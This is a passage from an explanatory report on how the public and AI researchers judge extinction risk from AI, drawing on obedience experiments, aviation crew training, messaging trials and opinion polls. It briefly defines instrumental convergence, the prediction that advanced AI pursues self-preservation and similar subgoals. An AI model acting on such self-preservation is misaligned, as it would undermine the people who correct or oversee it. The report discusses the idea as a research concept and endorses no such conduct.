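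Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists four reasons the order should have made the nurses suspicious: they did not know the caller, he gave the order by telephone, the hospital had not authorised the drug, and the dose was twice the maximum. When Hofling described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. Like the students who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment, these nurses expected far less obedience than the researchers found.

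But only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. The others had overlooked the limit, which is dangerous but different from obeying an order they thought was wrong. Hofling also gave every nurse the same order in the same circumstances, so his study can't show which part of the situation led nurses to obey.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed several parts of Hofling's experiment. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well. They also knew the doctor who gave the order and could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a student revision card. The samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall in obedience from 95% to 11%.

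We can't tell how much of the fall came from knowing the drug and how much from having someone to ask. A nurse who has never heard of Astroten has little reason to trust her own judgement over a doctor's, whereas one who has given Valium many times can recognise an overdose. A colleague's support also makes it easier to refuse, as it did in Milgram's experiments. Nursing itself may have changed in the 11 years between the studies. Engaged followership doesn't obviously explain the difference, since both groups presumably cared about treating their patients. Most people who hear an official's assurance about AI know as little about it as Hofling's nurses did about Astroten, but unlike those nurses they have time to ask someone else.

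### Junior pilots and their captains

In December 1978, the captain of a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned that fuel was running low, but neither insisted on landing. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them (84%), crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The way the Board chose its cases almost guarantees a high figure, because when a first officer catches the captain's mistake in time, there is usually no accident for the Board to review. The figure therefore doesn't prove that junior pilots defer too much, though it is often taken as proof.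 If first officers also stayed silent about 84% of captains' mistakes on flights that landed safely, silence would be no more common on the accident flights.

A better clue in the review is that the captain was flying the plane in more than 80% of the accidents, though captains and first officers normally take about equal turns. We would expect this if first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers. But captains may take the controls when the weather is bad or something has gone wrong, which would also raise their share of the accidents.

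Simulator studies avoid the selection problem because researchers can create the same mistake on every flight. In a 1971 study by Charles Harper and colleagues, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the final approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the simulated plane hit the ground because the first officer did not take over in time. Some first officers may have been slow to notice, so the result does not measure deference alone.

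After the Portland crash, investigators recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United introduced one of the first courses two years later. This training became known as crew resource management. It teaches junior pilots to state a concern plainly, repeat it if the captain ignores it and, in an emergency, take control. Captains learn to ask for objections.

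Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, and many studies found that it improved their attitudes and behaviour in simulators. The review could not establish that the training prevented accidents. Airline crashes are so rare that a single airline would need many years of flights to detect a difference. Airlines also adopted better simulators and ground-proximity warnings over the same decades, which makes the training's effect hard to isolate. The improvement in behaviour still suggests that people challenge authority more readily when their employer makes it part of the job.

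It is harder to say what training corrected, because a first officer may stay silent for different reasons. He may trust the captain's judgement, think an objection would be rude, or fear that an angry captain could damage his career. Only the first reason is epistemic deference. At Portland the first officer and the flight engineer knew the fuel was running low, so they had not simply adopted the captain's view that there was time to spare. The cockpit recording doesn't show why they didn't speak more forcefully.

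## Randomised trials of messages about AI risk

Most of the evidence so far concerns birds, floods or electric shocks, not AI. The most direct way to learn how people respond to warnings about AI is to randomly assign them to read different warnings and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance can explain, the warnings caused the difference.

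### Doomsday headlines and present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms.

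*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group read nothing. The other participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about the existential risk, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, depending on their group. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

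Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

The existential headlines raised the capability ratings for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the scale, the rise was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

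Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady, and in the first experiment the capability ratings for those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third, larger experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

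This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but participants can rate every danger highly, whereas editors and ministers have to choose which to deal with first. The control group had also lived through more than a year of news about AI and extinction. If that coverage had already distracted participants, five more headlines might have made little difference. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as evidence that people who worry more about one AI danger tend to worry more about the others. The rise of 0.18 fits that view, but the corresponding rise in the third experiment was smaller and not significant after correction.

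### Likely harms and large harms

People in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three main questions was about worry. AI already produces biased decisions and misinformation, so it is reasonable to expect more of them within ten years. People aren't neglecting the risk of extinction when they rate it as less likely than harms that are already happening.

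The impact ratings are more surprising, because people judged that existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate harms if they happened. This looks like scope insensitivity, since a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival should outweigh a rise in misinformation. The scale may partly explain the result, because it stops at 10. Someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 has only two points left to show how much worse extinction would be. The question also asked how "significant" the impact would be, and many people would call both outcomes very significant. A better question would ask how many jobs it would be worth losing to prevent a catastrophe, or how people would divide a budget between preventing job losses and preventing a catastrophe.

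### Longer articles and changes of wording

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) varied both text and pictures in a nationally representative American survey. One version of the text was a weak message, a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such text and 59% of those who read that AI could improve lives.

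A full article can have a larger effect. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Americans read a mock news story of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. Those who read about the risks rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did. The story about benefits raised the rating by 0.40 points. The risks in the story were mostly everyday ones, such as mistaken decisions, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write, so the result doesn't show that a story about extinction would have the same effect.

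The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either story. They could not do this for the control group, which had no story to read, so the people left in the three groups may have differed in patience or interest. Comparing the two story groups is more reliable, and the gap between them was 1.2 points.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested longer texts about catastrophe. They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on the severe dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons, and questioned them before and after reading. Afterwards, readers were less inclined to say that AI is good for society. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. Readers also lost confidence in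 safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the articles' subject. With only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed an effect. All readers also got one set of questions about control and safety testing before reading and a different set after, which may explain some of the change in answers about testing. But the pattern is what we would expect from the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge by general feeling. A frightening article may make people dislike AI more without making a specific catastrophe seem more likely.

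The study mainly tested whether readers respond differently when writers describe AI in human terms, for instance by saying that nobody understands how models "think". Another 718 people read explanatory articles with or without such language. For all but one of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured little or no difference between the two versions.

Other small changes, such as the choice of pronoun, may matter more. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links the use of "we" instead of "I" to a stronger sense that AI is a threat, and proposes that "we" broadens what people consider. A reader who thinks about "us" may picture harm to a whole society rather than only to her own job. This fits a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, in which people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their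 own lives. But the threat people have in mind could be anything from unemployment to extinction.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, a preprint, reports that people saw AI as more of an existential threat after learning about social media on which AI agents talk only to one another. The effect was strongest among heavy users of AI. Self-justification would predict the weakest effect in this group, since heavy users have the most reason to tell themselves that AI is safe.

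### A message test by campaigners

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that people quote most often against extinction warnings. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

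The test used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set, with the aim of finding out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

People choose one message in every set as most compelling and one as least compelling, so the scores must average about zero however good or bad the messages are. An extinction message chosen as most compelling in 15% of its appearances and as least compelling in 35% would score −0.20, whether all 18 messages persuaded people to sign a petition or none did. The test therefore shows which messages people prefer, but it had no control group and did not measure attitudes before and after, so it can't show whether a message about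 extinction changes anyone's mind.

Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what someone could write about it. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. One or two badly worded messages could also have lowered the average for existential risk.

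In the campaigners' own focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss, the theme that respondents found most compelling, may therefore not be the one that leads the most people to act.

### The proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail for psychological reasons, because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage poorly with information unconnected to their own experience. The message test did not vary any of these factors, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI.

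Trippenbach and colleagues' results even count against their first explanation, that reminders of death drive people away. They base it on terror management theory, some of whose classic experiments failed to replicate in large studies. If the explanation were right, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as messages about extinction, but they did better. People also sought out stories about death. As Trippenbach and colleagues point out, searches for "AI suicide" surged after news reports about the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, and far outnumbered searches for "AI extinction".

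Exponential growth bias might explain why people expect dangerous AI later than specialists do, but it would not explain why a message that states the danger does worse than a message about jobs. Readers can understand either message without forecasting growth.

The third barrier is the most plausible, but the research behind it is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but this doesn't mean that they ignore dangers they have never experienced. The survey by Clearer Thinking found more concern for society than for oneself, which is hard to explain if people respond mainly to what affects their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They argue that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through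 the Second World War. This may be right, but then the problem is the lack of a precedent, which is also a reason to think something unlikely.

Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take extinction seriously and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also protect against catastrophe, so they had little reason to want existential risk to come last. But the foundation's earlier survey had suggested that jobs and relationships were the best themes, which gave them a reason to want those themes to do well.

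### An audience at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues expected most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI. About 180 people attended his talk on the book at Harvard in March 2026.

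*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded.

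The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median makes the change look larger than it was because it moved up a whole range once enough answers near the middle crossed a single boundary.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
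|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if they were learning something, since people who already know an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event, and those whom Soares had just persuaded might have felt in retrospect that they had known little. The fall among experts is based on two people.

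This was not a randomised trial, and nobody compared the audience with similar people who had stayed at home or heard a different speaker. Kestin and Soares report that the shifts were 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that best fits them than if people had been equally likely to move up or down. That rules out chance, but not the possibility that people gave the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People who left without answering the second survey may have been less impressed, and most of the audience already thought the danger was great. The results show that an hour of argument doesn't make such an audience turn away from the subject, but they tell us little about how other people would respond.

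### Belief, policy and action

People often quote these studies together as evidence about whether extinction messages "work", but they measured different outcomes.

| Outcome | Source and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing an existential catastrophe | Hoes and Gilardi, randomised | Up 0.25–0.28 on a scale of 1–5 |
| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Kestin and Soares, before and after | Mean up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
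| AI's effect on society | Hou and colleagues, before and after | Less positive |
| Support for federal regulation | *Science Communication* experiment, randomised | Up 0.21 on a scale of 1–7 |
| Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority | Kestin and Soares, before and after | Up from 93% to 96% |
| Most compelling message | Trippenbach and colleagues, forced choice | Existential risk last of six themes |

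Views of AI changed more than views of policy. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the story about risks lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points but raised their support for regulation by only about a quarter as much. Support may have risen less because many people already wanted regulation. Similarly, Coleman and colleagues lowered people's threshold for making extinction the top priority but barely changed how people wanted to spend money.

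No row in the table measures issue priority in the strict sense, because the Harvard audience could agree that extinction is a global priority without ranking any other issue below it. The rows don't measure action either. Hoes and Gilardi invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development in their first experiment, but dropped the petition from their third and largest experiment to focus on beliefs.

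All of these results also come from questions people answered in the same session as they read the messages. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months could have different effects. They could be larger, if each new story adds to the last, or disappear by the following week, as the surge of interest after a distant flood eventually does.

### Neglect, disbelief or a demand for evidence

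A weaker response to extinction messages could have at least three causes. People may accept that the danger is real but respond less because it is abstract. They may not believe the danger is real. Or they may be open to believing it but want better evidence than a headline gives them, which is reasonable.

Disbelief or a demand for evidence explains the results so far somewhat better than neglect does. Participants in the headline experiments rated existential risks as less likely than other harms, but no less important if they happened. The newcomers at Harvard, who heard an hour of argument rather than a slogan, raised their estimates. But neither study varied how abstract the danger was, so neither can rule out neglect.

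A better trial would take one danger, such as an AI-caused power grid failure that kills a million people, and describe it in several ways. Some participants would read an account modelled on a real blackout, and others would read only the figures. Everyone would learn about the same remedy, with the same cost and chance of success. Participants would then state how likely they thought the disaster was, rank it against other problems, and decide how much of a £5 bonus to give to an organisation working on the remedy. The researchers would ask again a month later.

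If people who read only the figures gave less than those who read a vivid story, they might be neglecting an abstract danger or might find it less believable. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could tell half of each group to suppose that the chance is 5% and to choose on that basis. If the gap in donations disappeared in that half, disbelief would be the likely cause. If it remained, people would be neglecting the abstract danger, since they would be treating the same accepted odds differently depending on the description. Comparing only people who ended up with the same probability would not settle this, because those who believed a dry list of figures may differ from those who believed a vivid story.

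The trial would also have to vary the evidence to test whether people demand a reasonable amount of it. Suppose participants read about a safety test that flags 80% of dangerous AI systems and 8% of safe ones. A flag should multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by ten, so someone who initially put the probability at 1% should raise it to about 9%. The researchers could describe an equally accurate test for systems that would destroy jobs, and compare people who started with the same probability for either outcome. If people raised their estimates less for catastrophe than for job losses, they would be demanding more evidence of catastrophe than its low initial probability justifies.

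Knowing the correct probability of a danger doesn't settle how much evidence people should want before they act. The title of *Big bang, low bar* sums up one answer, that a danger with enormous consequences deserves attention on weaker evidence than a minor danger does. Someone who accepts this can still reasonably want more evidence before supporting an expensive remedy than before supporting research.

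Such a trial would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two equal groups, researchers need about 3,100 people in total. To detect whether that difference changes by 0.1 when people assume the same probability, they need to compare four groups. With the same total, each group would be half the size and the variance of the estimate would be four times as large, so they need about 12,600 people, more than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

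## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Trials of messages measure how much a warning changes people's answers, but surveys are better evidence of what people already think. If the public underestimates the risk of extinction from AI, surveys should find that people think it unlikely or give it little priority.

### Expecting extinction without ranking it

One poll of American voters seems to show people accepting that AI is dangerous but not caring much about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which is about 93% of those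 who thought it likely.

The 93% is less striking than it looks, because 94% of all voters left AI out of their top two issues. If expecting extinction made no difference to people's priorities, 94% of the 27% who expected it, or about 25% of all voters, would have left AI out, which is what the magazine found. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Oddly, thinking AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

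"Don't care" is still an overstatement, since a voter who could choose only two issues may have ranked AI third. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. His evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This evidence is about jobs, though, and people might respond to the risk of extinction differently.

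Voters may also feel that they can't do anything about the danger, at least by voting. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A voter who expects both parties to handle AI equally badly can't use the issue to choose between them, however worried she is.

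Some of the 27% may not believe what they told the pollster. People who have never considered a question can make up an answer on the spot. Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, warned about such "pseudo-opinions" when it surveyed 2,444 Americans in April 2023. It found that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, yet 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. But only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, so respondents were at least paying attention to the time frame.

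The Argument's poll can't separate these explanations, and of them only neglect would be a psychological bias. A pollster could start by asking the same voters again a month later, to see how many still expect extinction. The pollster could then ask those who do what they think the government could achieve and how they would divide a budget between AI safety and other problems.

### How the question changes the answer

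In another survey by the same think tank, Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. So although 1% was the most common single answer, about half of respondents gave roughly 15% or more. A writer could use the same survey to call the public complacent or alarmed, depending on which figure they quoted.

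The 15% is also hard to reconcile with the survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century from any cause at 5%. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes combined. Different people answered the two surveys, so the respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but neither figure can be taken as the public's settled estimate.

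Asking about AI by name also brings it to mind. In 2024 Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When the polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, even though most seem to have chosen only two causes instead of three.

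People may leave AI off their lists because they haven't thought of it or because they fear sounding silly. In 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for signs of embarrassment by asking people what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. Someone who hides an unpopular opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap is small, and people may have misjudged what others think.

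American polls in 2026 have found that between about a quarter and three quarters of people take the danger seriously, depending on the question. The results in the table come from The Argument, YouGov (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

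| Source | When | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | The growth of AI carries a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| YouGov | March–April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune | September | Moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
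| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Opinion may have changed between April and October, but it can't have fallen by 40 points in the few weeks between the Quinnipiac poll and the ABC poll. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it without calling it a high risk. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that "concerned" could refer to how likely people think extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel.

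AI campaign groups also commission polls, and they choose the questions and which answers to publicise. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter regulation, released a poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development. Rethink Priorities also has an interest, because it advises organisations that want to reduce such risks. It told respondents that some technology leaders opposed a pause in some AI research, and 51% supported a pause. YouGov had found support of 58–61% with three other wordings, one of which also mentioned opposition.

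Pollsters with no stake in AI policy have since found a similar preference. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development. 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, which may explain much of the gap between that poll's 55% and Quinnipiac's combined 77%.

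### What AI researchers think

AI researchers don't agree on a probability of extinction, so there is no single expert estimate to compare with the public's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

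The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3% would bring the total to about 12% at most, more than any single topic received. Like The Argument's question about top issues, this question measured priority rather than probability.

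Researchers express much more concern when asked whether they should be concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, in which 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

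Field also tested how well experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

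The experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not having read the research, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. He recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and about ten people who know the terms and fear the outcome could produce much of the correlation. When he randomly assigned the experts to read different articles, including three with warnings about technology, their opinions barely changed.

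In other surveys, experts are more optimistic than the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments in AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of 1,013 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

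The median researcher in Katja Grace's 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median American gave 15%, three times as high, for extinction alone. If those researchers are the standard, the public is overestimating the risk.

But the standard depends on which researchers are surveyed. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. In most of these surveys, few of the people invited responded. Field had responses from about 10%, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because it treats them as privileged forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. A person who builds image classifiers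 knows far more about AI than the public does, but may not know more about how governments would respond to a system that escaped human control.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at companies were also more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Self-justification could explain this, but self-selection could explain it equally well.

### Bad for society, not so bad for me

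Many people expect AI to do more harm to society than to themselves. In the YouGov survey, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting positive effects was 31% for both questions, so the gap isn't clear evidence of complacency. When asked about their own lives, people were more likely to say that AI's effects would be neither good nor bad, or that they weren't sure. They also expected AI to affect their own lives less, with 61% saying it would affect society a lot and 19% saying the same of their own lives.

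The ABC poll found a smaller gap in October, when 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. Almost everyone in that poll chose good or bad, so people who would have given YouGov a neutral answer had to choose one. Opinions may also have changed in the months between the polls.

For most harms, such a gap doesn't prove that anyone is wrong. If AI destroys a fifth of all jobs, every worker can correctly predict serious harm to society, and four fifths of them can also correctly predict that they will keep their jobs. People may also be too optimistic about their own prospects, a pattern that the psychologist Neil Weinstein documented in 1980. Or they may have read many articles about AI's effects on the economy but none about its effects on their own work.

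Extinction is different because it would include the person answering. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within her lifetime but expects no harm to herself has made a mistake. None of these surveys asked people about both extinction and harm to themselves, so the gap they found is not evidence that people make this mistake.

Brauner and colleagues dropped ratings of risk to society from their analysis because they correlated so strongly with ratings of risk to oneself. People may still have rated the risk to themselves as lower, since the correlation would be perfect even if everyone rated every risk exactly two points lower for themselves than for society.

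### Does using AI calm people down?

Self-justification predicts that people who use AI often will worry less about it, but they also know better what it can do, which could make them worry more. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, used a December 2022 Pew survey of American workers to investigate which effect is stronger. Of the 5,145 workers he analysed, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

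Nobody knows how much AI will affect each worker, so Ford did not try to judge whether 40% was too low. He compared how strongly the two expectations were linked among heavy and lighter users of AI. If users find reasons to think that their own jobs are safe, the link should be weaker among heavy users. If seeing AI at work makes the danger feel real, the link should be stronger among them. If people have a fixed habit of thinking that bad things happen to others, the link should be equally strong in both groups.

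The link was stronger among heavy users. Workers who expected a major impact on workers generally were more likely to expect one on themselves than workers who didn't, by about 50 percentage points among heavy users and about 40 among lighter users. Heavy users were no more worried about workers in general than lighter users once Ford had adjusted for industry, age, income, education and other traits.

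This is weak evidence against self-justification. A heavy user may do work that AI is more likely to change, and we can't infer her daily tasks from her industry alone. Ford also describes the answers as "concern", but Pew asked about a "major impact", which could be welcome. The survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few of the heavy users can have relied on chatbots for long, and none of the questions was about extinction.

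Other findings on familiarity with AI are mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI, and another in which people familiar with AI trusted it more. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed American adults for *Trust, experience, and innovation* and list experience with chatbots, gender, trust in science and support for a precautionary approach to new technology among the factors linked to respondents' level of concern. The last three could affect both who uses a chatbot and who worries about AI. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would have to give a random group of non-users a chatbot for a few months, then compare their fears with those of non-users who went without.

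### People who expect the world to end

Some people expect the end of the world for reasons unrelated to AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited people from a range of religious groups, so the national figure may be different.

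Billet and colleagues measured several beliefs about the end of the world, including how soon it will come, whether humans or a god will cause it, and whether it will be a good thing. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as economic collapse or technological dangers including unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem. Those who expected a god to end the world were less supportive of such measures.

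Expecting the world to end therefore doesn't make everyone give up. This expectation may also help explain The Argument's result. A voter who believes a god has fixed the date of the end might agree that AI will cause it but see no reason to list AI as a political issue. Nobody has checked how many of the 27% think this way. Only about a fifth of Billet's participants read about technological risk, and as Petrova notes, a survey can't show that the beliefs caused the responses. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk yet supported more extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers.

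### Trust in companies, government and scientists

Surveys find very little trust in AI companies, which counts against the idea that people dismiss AI risk because they trust these companies' reassurances. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said they had not much trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all, and only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

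Trust in the government is also low, but many Americans apparently still want it to help set safety standards for AI. Pew found in September 2025 that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. President Donald Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards.

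In October 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That confidence can't lead people to a single view on AI, because scientists disagree about it.

These figures are evidence against the idea that the public as a whole too readily believes reassuring executives and officials. Smaller groups may still follow a leader they trust. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Republicans may have taken their view from Trump or had other reasons for it, and we can't determine which from a poll taken at one time.

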